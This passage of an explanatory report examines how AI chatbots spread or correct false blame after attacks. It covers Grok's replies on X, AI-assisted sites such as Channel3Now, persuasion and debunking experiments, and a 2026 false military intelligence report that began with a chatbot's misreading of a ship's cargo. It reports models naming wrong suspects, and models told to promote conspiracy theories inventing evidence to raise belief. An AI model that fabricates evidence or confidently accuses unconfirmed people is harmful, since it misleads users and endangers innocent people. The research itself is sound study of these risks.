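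Users who asked Grok to verify a post typically did so about six hours after it appeared, some 15 hours before the first helpful note. If views double every three hours, a correction that arrives 15 hours sooner reduces total views by a factor of 32, but only if it is accurate and reaches the people spreading the claim.

It isn't safe to assume that Grok's replies are accurate or widely seen. Bobek and colleagues did not check Grok's accuracy, but they cite a separate study in which it agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time. In their own data, the median Grok reply received 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. A correct answer may therefore satisfy the person who asked while the original post keeps spreading. Grok's replies also don't seem to prompt other people to correct the post. Posts that attracted more requests to Grok were not significantly more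 likely to get a helpful note, after the researchers controlled for factors such as the post's popularity.

These timings cover all kinds of posts, including entertainment, from Grok's first three months as a public participant on X. People may ask much sooner after a major attack. The usefulness of the answer then depends mostly on whether accurate information is available yet. If the police have already described the suspect, as they did within two hours in Liverpool, a chatbot can immediately give that description to anyone who asks, in almost any language. More than half of the requests to Grok were not in English, so its answers could reach people whom British police statements normally miss.

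### How many people get news from chatbots

The share of people who use AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The figures come from a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, the University of Oxford says. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use ranged from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest.

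Much of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports that chatbot use for news is not rising in the UK or the US. About one in ten US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite.

Even these figures probably overstate how many people would learn about an attack from a chatbot. Of the people who get news from chatbots, 35% said they use them for "the latest news", which would be roughly three or four in every hundred people surveyed. Another use, asking follow-up questions about the news, was reported by 42%, and a third ask whether a source is reliable. After an attack, people who use chatbots in either of these ways could ask about a rumour they have already seen.

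AI summaries in search engines could reach many more people, since users don't have to seek them out. But the Reuters Institute reports that Google switches its AI Overviews off for some news searches, particularly those about breaking news, and shows links to news stories instead. This removes much of the risk if Google recognises that a search is about breaking news. That is harder when someone types only a person's name, as people did with Hunter Kozak after the Kirk shooting. Such a search looks like a background question, and Overviews remain available for background questions related to the news.

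Bobek and colleagues collected a sample of the questions people put to Grok, so they do not give a total. In 17.8% of the sampled requests, users asked whether something was true, and in another 36.6% they asked for information. About 12% of exchanges concerned crime and 9.5% war, with some counted under both. Three-quarters of the users had tagged Grok only once in the sample, so many may have just been trying it out.

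The median reply gets 44 impressions, so most wrong answers on X go almost unseen, but a few can reach as many people as a post from a famous account. The Independent reported two million views for Grok's false claim about a London protest video, as many as about 45,000 typical replies would get. A typical reply is therefore a poor guide to the danger.

### Answers that nobody else sees

When Grok replies in public, other users can point out a mistake. But if a chatbot privately tells someone that a neighbour carried out an attack, no fact-checker sees the answer and the neighbour has no chance to deny it.

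Researchers can put the same question to the chatbot, but they may get a different answer, and they don't know which questions people are really asking. Besides the user, usually only the company that runs the chatbot could find out. Users can check the answers they get, but many don't. In 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4%, fewer than half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

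A false answer from an AI also does less damage when only one person sees it. It starts to spread when that person repeats it, and from then on it looks like any other rumour.

Most of Grok's public replies are deep in a thread, where casual readers rarely see them. People can correct these replies but seldom do.

### One mistake, many people

A chatbot can give many people the same wrong answer, a problem known as correlated error. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot who carried out each of many attacks, and 5% of its answers are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 5,000 people get a false name after each attack, but the names differ, so no innocent person faces thousands of accusers. If the errors are perfectly correlated, everyone gets the right name after 19 attacks out of 20, on average, and all 100,000 people get the same wrong name after the other one.

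The average error rate is the same in both cases, so accuracy tests that report only an average cannot distinguish them. The second case is much more dangerous, because people who threaten a suspect or gather outside his home have to agree on who he is.

Real chatbots fall somewhere in between. Grok's replies about the invented hero of Bondi Beach were consistent for about an hour and then diverged. Chatbots from different companies are also somewhat less likely to make the same mistake, since Suzgun and colleagues found that the six models they tested used noticeably different sources for the same news. But this helps less when chatbots can find only a rumour. The sources can also overlap across languages. Models answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, so an error on one English page could reach people who don't read English.

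Many people can hear the same false accusation at once without AI, as Seven's viewers did when the Australian network wrongly named Benjamin Cohen as the Bondi Junction killer. Seven could at least apologise to the same audience. A chatbot normally corrects itself only when somebody asks again, and the people who got the wrong answer may never do so. However, when a company fixes its system, the fix applies to every user, whereas nobody could correct 18,000 separate accounts repeating a rumour in this way.

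### Channel3Now

The usual example of an automated system spreading false blame is Channel3Now, the website that published an invented name for the Southport attacker. *How a network of falsehoods helped inflame Britain's anti-immigrant riots* (2024), by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, traces the site's history. The site had operated as Fox3 Now, Fox5 Now and Fox7 Now until the American company Fox Media complained, and in August 2023 an arbitration panel ordered the transfer of those web addresses. It reappeared as Channel3Now the next month. It carried many advertisements and mostly covered American crime.

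The site's article about Southport had no byline. Its X account had fewer than 3,500 followers, but Full Fact (2024) suggests that the site's claim to be a legitimate news outlet may have helped the story spread. Many larger accounts cited it. Two days later the site apologised and promised to avoid such errors in future.

The name almost certainly originated before Channel3Now published it. Barth's Notes' *Channel3Now Website Controller Arrest* (2024), a blog post, compares the wording and punctuation of the early versions and reconstructs a chain from Bernie Spofforth's post to another X user, then to a news aggregator in Nigeria, and finally to Channel3Now. The Nigerian site even copied the X user's complaint about "our pathetic government", which makes no sense coming from Nigeria. According to the blog, Spofforth and the other X user may have shared an unknown source. But each later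 version closely matches an earlier one, which is good evidence that Channel3Now copied the claim.

It is less clear whether a person or a program did the copying. The main evidence for automation is the Turing Institute's finding that the owners used an AI content service, and Stockwell adds that human oversight appeared to be minimal. Unsupervised software would be expected to copy a trending claim word for word, including the mistake about MI6, but careless people do that too.

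*The real story of the news website accused of fuelling riots*, a BBC investigation reprinted by The Namibian, found real people behind the site. A man calling himself Kevin claimed that more than 30 people in four countries worked for it. He called the false name "an error, not intentional" and blamed a team in the UK. The BBC concluded that the site was a business and found no evidence to link the false story to the Russian state. VOA doubted that such poor work needed 30 people, and found that one of the site's two identifiable journalists might be using an identity stolen from a Canadian racing driver.

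The other journalist was Farhan Asif, who lived in Lahore, Pakistan. The site went offline hours after ITV News (2024) confronted him. Pakistani investigators then arrested him. Their case file, seen by the newspaper Dawn, says he admitted running the Channel3Now account on X but maintained that he had only reposted the claim from an account called "Bernie". He also admitted misleading the BBC about his accomplices. Journalism Pakistan reports that a court acquitted him after an investigator said that the claim had circulated widely before Asif shared it and that there was no evidence against him.

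If Asif's account is true, a person chose to repost the false name. But statements a suspect makes to investigators under arrest are weak evidence, and Asif's statement is about the X account, so it does not show how the website's article was produced. His account also weakens the BBC's evidence that the site had a large staff. One man producing a steady stream of American crime stories from Lahore would probably have needed software to do much of the writing. Most likely, AI helped keep the site running cheaply and a person was involved in spreading this claim. Nobody has shown that a program found and published the name by itself.

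Cheap production matters because the rewards are small. The BBC cites X users who estimated that they earned $10–20 per million views. At that rate, the 27 million first-day impressions of the Southport speculation would have earned the people who posted it about $270 to $540 in total. That income could not support a newsroom, but someone whose articles cost almost nothing to produce could make a profit, especially with advertising on a website as well. The Independent reports that the Turing Institute researchers cite a figure of about 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, many with little or no human oversight. This figure does not measure how many people read the sites.

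### Accounts run by AI

A chatbot responds only when prompted, but an AI-run account could post false claims about an attack on its own, reply to critics and vary its wording to make the copies harder to detect. There is much less evidence that AI-run accounts have done this after attacks than talk of "bots" would suggest.

The best-documented case is the inauthentic accounts that pushed the immigrant rumour in Liverpool. Stockwell presents them as an example of the opportunities AI offers for spreading material, but does not show that a language model wrote their posts or controlled them. Such accounts can operate without AI, since a person can run several fake profiles by hand and simple programs have reposted messages for many years.

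Europe Invasion, an X account that made one of the most viewed early posts about Southport, shows signs of manipulation, but they don't prove that AI ran it. Loucaides reports that it had about 43,500 followers but had received more than 130 million impressions since July 27, two days before the attack. Marc Owen Jones told him that it was "clearly using manipulation". The account dated from 2010, but its owners had deleted everything from before February 2024, which suggests that they had bought or repurposed it. The day before the Southport attack, it amplified a false rumour that Somalis had killed a woman in Suffolk. Elon Musk, who owns X, also replied to its posts, and his attention alone would explain a good part of their reach.

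There is better evidence that people use AI to produce material for such accounts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) examined Britain Today, a social media page that posts anti-Muslim content, much of it with AI-generated images. The Bureau describes a business model in which income matters more than ideology and hostile posts are the quickest way to get attention. Other posts put false or offensive captions on genuine footage, which requires no AI. A page like this can build an audience over months and already have it when an attack happens.

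### Whether demand sets the limit

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier gave the best-known argument for scepticism in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They contend that misinformation is limited by demand, not supply. In their view, anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they could read, while most people see few of them and prefer mainstream news. If AI produced ten times as many false stories, people would have no more time to read them and no more interest in them.

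Southport supports them in one respect. People were so eager to blame a Muslim that they named one within hours and repeated the name tens of thousands of times, with at most marginal help from AI. Another thousand machine-written posts would probably have added little. The Reuters Institute survey also supports them. It found that people who follow the news most intensively are more than twice as likely to get news from chatbots as people who look at it once a day, and that use is also above average on the far left and far right. Chatbots are therefore mainly giving answers to people who already had plenty of other sources.

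But the argument relies on accurate news being easy to find, and during an unfolding attack it often isn't. Someone who asks who carried out a stabbing wants the truth, but for the first few hours no reliable source may be able to provide it. A false answer then faces little competition, even among people who would normally ignore rumours. Demand for an answer is high, and the supply of answers determines whether people get a false one. A chatbot that guesses can give misinformation to someone who wasn't looking for it.

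How much AI matters depends on the kind of false blame. People can blame a group they already distrust with almost no prompting, as Americans did after the Oklahoma City bombing. But they cannot guess the name of an uninvolved stranger. Nobody would have suspected a retired banker in Toronto of shooting Charlie Kirk unless a person or machine had first named him.

Even before the authorities identify an attacker, people can spread false names without AI. Reddit users falsely accused Sunil Tripathi, and a television network falsely accused Benjamin Cohen. AI makes it easier and quicker to produce another name. Once the authorities have identified the real attacker, accurate reports become plentiful and the sceptics' argument mostly holds again. Extra false answers can therefore do the most harm in the hours, or perhaps couple of days, before that.

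## Whether a chatbot makes false blame more convincing

A post on X makes a false accusation in the same words to everyone, and readers who doubt it have to look elsewhere for more information. A chatbot can respond to their doubts directly. If someone objects that the accused man lives in another country, it can answer within seconds in the neutral tone of a reference book, adding details and links to web pages. A determined friend could do much the same, but a chatbot can do it for thousands of people at once.

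### What makes a conversation persuasive

The largest experiments on this subject concern political opinions, not attacks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults. In each conversation, they had a model argue for a position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people about 10 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group that had no conversation. Reading a 200-word message by the same model moved them about 7 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

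A single short message is therefore about two-thirds as persuasive as a nine-minute conversation. Grok's public replies after the Kirk shooting were more like the short message.

The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

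When told to rely on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help persuade people, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information. Persuasiveness depended on how many claims the model made, probably because people cannot check them all while they are talking.

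Few facts are confirmed while an attack is unfolding, so a chatbot has little to persuade people with unless it draws on rumours, which contain plenty of names, sightings and supposed motives.

It is less clear whether chatbots persuade better than people do, which matters because people start most rumours. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes earlier comparisons as inconsistent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports its finding in its title. But people often hear rumours from relatives and neighbours, whom they may trust more than any expert.

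### Talking people out of a false belief

The best-known experiment of this kind used AI to correct people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later, but it barely changed among people who discussed an unrelated subject with the AI.

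*Just the Facts* (2026) raises the possibility that part of this effect came from how the researchers measured belief. Participants gave their first rating just after setting out their evidence, when they may have felt unusually sure. But the people who discussed something else answered in the same order, so that order cannot easily explain the difference between the groups.

Old conspiracy theories are easy to rebut in one respect, because people have been writing rebuttals of them for decades. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether AI could rebut new ones soon after an attack. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and another 6 to 8 days after the killing of Charlie Kirk. The results cover 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial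 views about the event. Within a week of the attempt on Trump, 12% of Americans believed that Democratic operatives had planned it.

Half the participants spent an average of about seven minutes talking to a Google Gemini model that tried to change their minds. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts, and the rest debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group's belief in their own theory fell about 7 points more than the pet group's and about 6 points more than the list group's.

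After the assassination attempt on Trump, hardly anything was known about the gunman's motives. The AI relied more on caution and less on facts than it does with old conspiracy theories. It pointed out that an unanswered question is not evidence of a plot, asked what evidence would change the person's mind, and recommended reliable sources. This suggests that a chatbot can make a false accusation less convincing without knowing who was responsible. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not randomly vary these tactics and cannot say which ones worked.

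Both experiments also took place after the authorities had named the gunman, and they mainly dealt with suspicions of cover-ups and hidden backers. They therefore do not show whether a chatbot can clear a wrongly accused stranger in the first few hours after an attack.

In 34 conversations about Kirk, the AI wrongly told people that he had not been murdered, as Grok had also done. He had been dead for about a week by then. Excluding these conversations made no real difference to the immediate results, but the error was serious because a company using such a system to correct rumours would have spread a false claim itself.

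Some evidence suggests that the effect carries over to later attacks. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. People who had been through the first debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second incident would stay hidden. But in the Kirk experiment, people who had been through the debunking conversation were no less suspicious than those who had read the list or talked about pets when a mass shooting took place at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

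### Talking people into one

The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told an AI to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

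Results were similar with the standard version, which kept its safeguards. One participant was 49% sure that the government was spreading "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released by aircraft, to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, that rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims, reduced it to 10%.

Corrections generally worked well, and in the first experiment they left people less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start. The AI also moved more people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory (16%) than when it argued in favour (7%). But the AI gave these corrections straight after the false claims and told people it had misled them. After an attack, someone who gets a wrong name from a chatbot may never see a correction.

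Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also helped. It then raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third as much as in the first experiment, and was still about as good at lowering belief as before. Some of the remaining rise came from true facts arranged to mislead. A chatbot could similarly make an innocent man look guilty of a stabbing by truthfully mentioning that he lives nearby, owns knives and has a criminal record.

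The fourth experiment compared four leading models, which were allowed to invent evidence. The table also includes the three GPT-4o versions from the earlier experiments.

| System told to promote the theory | Average change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
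| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini with about half their share of false claims, so a larger share of false claims did not make a model more convincing. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. So a company can build a capable model that is hard to use this way, but the other three models show that companies do not always do so.

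These experiments show more about what a propagandist could do with a chatbot than about the effect of an unintended error. The researchers told the AI to persuade people and, in most of the experiments, allowed it to lie. As far as anyone knows, nobody told Grok to convince X users that Michael Mallinson had shot Kirk. But a mistaken answer may still look convincing. In the first experiment, people rated the misleading AI's arguments slightly higher than the accurate one's (4.1 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale).

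A chatbot can therefore strengthen or weaken false blame, depending mainly on what it says. The difference between the two kinds of conversation was largest, at about 39 points, for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an "inside job", which is an example of false blame.

### When Grok gives its verdict in public

People on X already use chatbots to settle arguments. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites Renault and colleagues, who counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Republicans were overrepresented among those asking Grok, and Democrats among those asking Perplexity.

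Users often treat Grok's answers as authoritative, according to The Debrief, a science and technology news site. But some people want support more than information. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 12.5% of requests were part of a debate, in which users challenged a view or looked for arguments to support one. These users can quote an answer that helps their case and ignore one that doesn't.

Grok may be a better fact-checker than the 54% agreement with professionals mentioned earlier suggests. *Fact-check?* reports 57.9% agreement, based on 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers had rated. The professionals agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time, so many of these posts were probably hard to judge. Still, if Grok wrongly accuses someone of murder, the accusation can harm that person even if the post was hard to judge.

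*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that correct headline labels from AI fact-checkers raised trust in true news and lowered trust in false news among both liberals and conservatives. If people trust a chatbot's labels whatever their politics, a wrong label may also mislead both groups.

People who use Grok in an argument also seem to attract less hostility. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies that corrected false claims, including claims that mass shootings were staged. Within a day, other users had personally insulted 36 of the 50 people who wrote corrections without AI, but none of the 50 who used Grok.

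The difference is striking, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The Grok group included people who had only asked Grok whether a post was true, which is less provocative than telling the post's author that it is false. The study did not count insults aimed at Grok itself, and it recorded how people treated the person making the correction, not whether anyone believed the correction. Still, more people may be willing to correct rumours if they can do so without being insulted.

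None of these studies measured what readers on X believe after Grok wrongly confirms an accusation, although that case matters most for the person accused.

### Labels, warnings and corrections

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, combined 60 results from 24 publications on AI-generated misinformation, covering 33,801 participants. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work with the panel, describe the publications as randomised trials in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* and argue that text is now a bigger danger than fake images. People in more recent studies rated false AI-written text as more credible than people in earlier studies did, and were more sceptical of deepfakes. Fake footage can still fool people, though. The article begins with a former French ambassador sharing a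 fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

Most of the trials tested fixed text. Valenzuela and Herasimenka think the review may therefore underestimate the danger from chatbots, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results on conversations support this view. The trials also come mostly from the United States and Western Europe, so they provide little evidence about countries like India and Myanmar, where rumours have led to killings.

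The most reliable countermeasure in the review was to inform people before they saw the false material, for example by explaining that AI systems make mistakes. This made misinformation seem less credible by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a small to moderate effect. Results for labels varied much more, and the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* notes that the review advises against relying on them alone.

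Other experiments suggest why labels work less well than hoped. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans and stated their finding in their paper's title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. The messages changed people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*. The Debrief describes an experiment with 433 people in which an AI label made false posts more credible. Some people may take the label as a sign that a machine has worked out the answer impartially.

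A general warning may also lower people's trust in AI without changing how much a particular falsehood affects them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments in which a total of 1,223 people read a misleading AI-written article. Warning them in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence, but only a warning and a correction together removed it entirely.

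This does not directly contradict the IPIE review, which measured how credible people found the misinformation, not whether it still shaped their thinking. But the difference matters after an attack, because a notice that chatbots make mistakes gives readers no reason to think that this particular man is innocent. Someone has to find out that he was elsewhere before readers can be told so.

### From belief to violence

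The experiments above took place in calm conditions. The researchers paid people to answer questions, usually about a subject that did not affect them directly. Nobody had just heard that children in their town had been murdered, and nobody had friends urging them to come to a protest in an hour. Each participant also talked to a chatbot alone, whereas the riots described earlier involved crowds.

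Only the Kirk experiment asked about violence. Participants rated, among other things, how justified violence by members of their own party was. Support averaged about 12 out of 100 after both the debunking conversation and the one about pets. The debunking conversation weakened belief in the conspiracy theory without reducing support for violence. But support was already so low that it had little room to fall, and the experiment did not test whether a false accusation would have raised it.

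The best evidence on whether AI can get people to act comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The share who signed was higher than among people who had a neutral conversation, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

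The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it collected. They compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link. Supplying information was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the least effective of eight at getting people to sign.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. If false blame works the same way, the people most likely to act are those who already dislike the accused group and hardly need evidence of its guilt. As Horowitz argued about riots, a rumour can give such people a justification for what they already want to do. A chatbot that merely agrees with them could provide one too.

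The results show that AI can get people to sign a petition, but not that it can get them to do something dangerous like rioting. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, whereas a rioter may be injured or go to prison.

Sharing a claim falls between believing it and acting on it, and the evidence on sharing is more reassuring. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a supportive post fell by 24 percentage points. After it argued in favour, the proportion rose by less than 9 points for Claude, Grok and Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe. But these were mock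 posts about theories the participants were unsure of, and people who are angry after an attack may be less careful.

#### Why an average hides the danger

The same average rise in belief can pose different risks to the person accused. Suppose a chatbot's answer raises average belief in a man's guilt from 50 to 63 on a 100-point scale. Everyone could have moved from "unsure" to "quite likely", with nobody willing to act on it. The same rise could also occur if about a quarter of people became certain and the rest didn't change their minds, which would put the man in more danger.

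Even if researchers measured willingness to act, they would have trouble detecting a change that mattered. If a false answer doubled the share of people who would join an attack from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a standard calculation shows that an experiment would need about 470,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is six times as many as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited for their study of political opinions. Nor could an experiment test whether false answers cause real violence, because no ethics committee would let researchers provoke it.

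The effect is also limited outside experiments because few people have long conversations with a chatbot that disagrees with them. Even in the paid experiment after the attempt on Trump's life, 32 people quit the debunking conversation before finishing, compared with three in the group that discussed pets, which was about half the size. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) points out that generative AI did not have the outsized effect on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted. That is some reason to doubt that large effects in experiments carry over to public life. An effect too small to change an election could still lead to violence, though, because a few dozen people can burn down a hotel.

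#### What study could narrow the gap

Researchers could run an experiment about an invented attack. Participants would follow a made-up news feed in small groups. Some groups would have a chatbot that named the wrong suspect, named nobody, or corrected a rumour. Others would see the same false accusation in an ordinary post, so that the researchers could measure how much difference the chatbot made. The researchers could then record what participants did, such as passing the name on or giving up some of their own payment to fine other members of the suspect's group. No real person would be at risk, but participants would be much less angry than people are after a real attack.

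Outages offer a way to study real events. Müller and Schwarz used Facebook and internet outages to study attacks on refugees in Germany. Other researchers could check whether threats and hate crimes after a major attack are more common if a popular chatbot was working at the time than if it was down. Major attacks rarely coincide with outages, so collecting enough cases could take years.

AI companies could get evidence much sooner from their own records. After an attack, they could look at users who asked a chatbot who did it, and compare those who got a wrong name with those who were told that nobody knew yet. They could count how many in each group went on to ask for someone's home address or the time of a protest. People who ask leading questions are more likely to get a wrong name and may be angrier to begin with, so the companies would have to compare users who asked in similar words.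 Most people who ask for an address will never go there, and some may be journalists. Even so, these requests would be better evidence of the danger to an innocent person than ratings on a belief scale.

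## When the false report reaches a military

A false intelligence report has to convince only the handful of officials who can order an operation, whereas a rumour about an attack usually has to reach many thousands of people before a few dozen of them gather outside a mosque. The officials command ships, aircraft and missiles, and their troops can carry out the orders without being angry with anyone or having read the report.

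A military is in some ways less likely to be fooled, because its officials have trained analysts and secret sources, and they know that a wrong decision could end their careers. But outsiders are usually the ones who expose false claims, and they can't see a classified report. When Grok mistook an old video from Sudan for an Indian strike on Pakistan, its answer was public, so anyone who recognised the airport could object.

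Officials are also more likely to catch a false report if they check the evidence separately. Suppose three officials review a report, and each has an even chance of noticing a serious error. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all read the same summary and none looks at the underlying evidence, whatever misleads one will probably mislead the others, and all three will miss the error nearly half the time.

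### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and had come from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on September 18 in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

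The analyst responsible worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, which oversees US special forces in that region. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, describes the analyst asking a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. As Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the familiar format apparently made the report look like the product of ordinary analysis. A rumour gains credibility in much the same way when software rewrites it as a news article.

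Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

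CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and the published accounts do not explain why officials took a second look. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. According to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, an official told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft was already offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks that May.

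The chatbot may have made up the components, misread a real document, or attached a fact about one cargo to another. Many accounts call the error a hallucination, which usually means that the AI made something up. That would have been easier to catch, because anyone who opened the manifest and the intercepts would have found nothing about the components. A misreading would have been harder to spot without some knowledge of shipping or weapons parts.

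No official account fills these gaps. Schuler writes that the Pentagon and the special operations command did not respond to CNN, whereas Raw Story writes that they declined to comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Having four sources makes the report stronger than having one would, but all four are anonymous and spoke to CNN, and the later articles mostly repeat what CNN published.

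Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have since demanded that inspectors general investigate this and another reported failure, and find out whether there were others the public had not heard about (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). Their letter relied on public reports, so it does not independently confirm CNN's story. In October, the ranking members of two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on the use of AI to inform military operations (Wilkinson, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, 2026).

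#### How close it came to war

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is possible, since China could have retaliated if American forces had boarded its ship. But an older case suggests a milder outcome was also likely. In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship, which waited at sea for weeks until China agreed to let Saudi inspectors search it with American advisers present. They found no such chemicals. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but there was no fighting. However, nobody boarded the Yinhe by force, and the United States was not then at war with Iran.

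The false claim in the 2026 report was about a threat, not about who had carried out an attack. In that respect it was more like the Indian rumours about kidnappers than the Southport rumour. Officials who waited for certainty risked letting a real shipment through.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

Militaries have also acted on false reports that did not involve AI. On August 2, 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin, off the coast of North Vietnam. Two nights later, the Maddox and another destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported a second attack. In darkness and bad weather, the crews fired for hours at what they took to be enemy boats on radar.

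Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships from aboard the Maddox, said in a message the same day that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful". He suggested that freak weather had affected the radar and that overeager sonar operators had misheard. He also noted that nobody on the Maddox had seen an enemy boat, and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action.

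The message reached Washington about ten hours before President Lyndon Johnson announced retaliation on television. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked the admiral in charge of the Pacific to make sure that an attack had taken place, and further messages from the ships expressed less doubt. McNamara and the military chiefs also saw intercepted North Vietnamese messages that seemed to confirm the attack. American aircraft then bombed naval bases and an oil depot. North Vietnamese gunners shot down two of the planes. One pilot died and the other spent more than eight years as a prisoner. On August 7 Congress authorised the president to use force in South-East Asia, by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. Johnson relied on that resolution as he expanded the war.

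The second attack almost certainly never happened, as the National Security Agency (NSA) historian Robert Hanyok concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, an internal article that the agency declassified in 2005. Before the supposed battle, the NSA had warned the destroyers of an attack, but the messages it had intercepted were about salvaging boats damaged on August 2. The crews were therefore expecting an attack when strange echoes appeared on their radar. Officials in Washington took another intercept for a North Vietnamese report on the second battle, but it seems to have been two separate messages combined. In an earlier translation, the North Vietnamese had lost two "comrades", but in the version sent to Washington they had lost two "ships".

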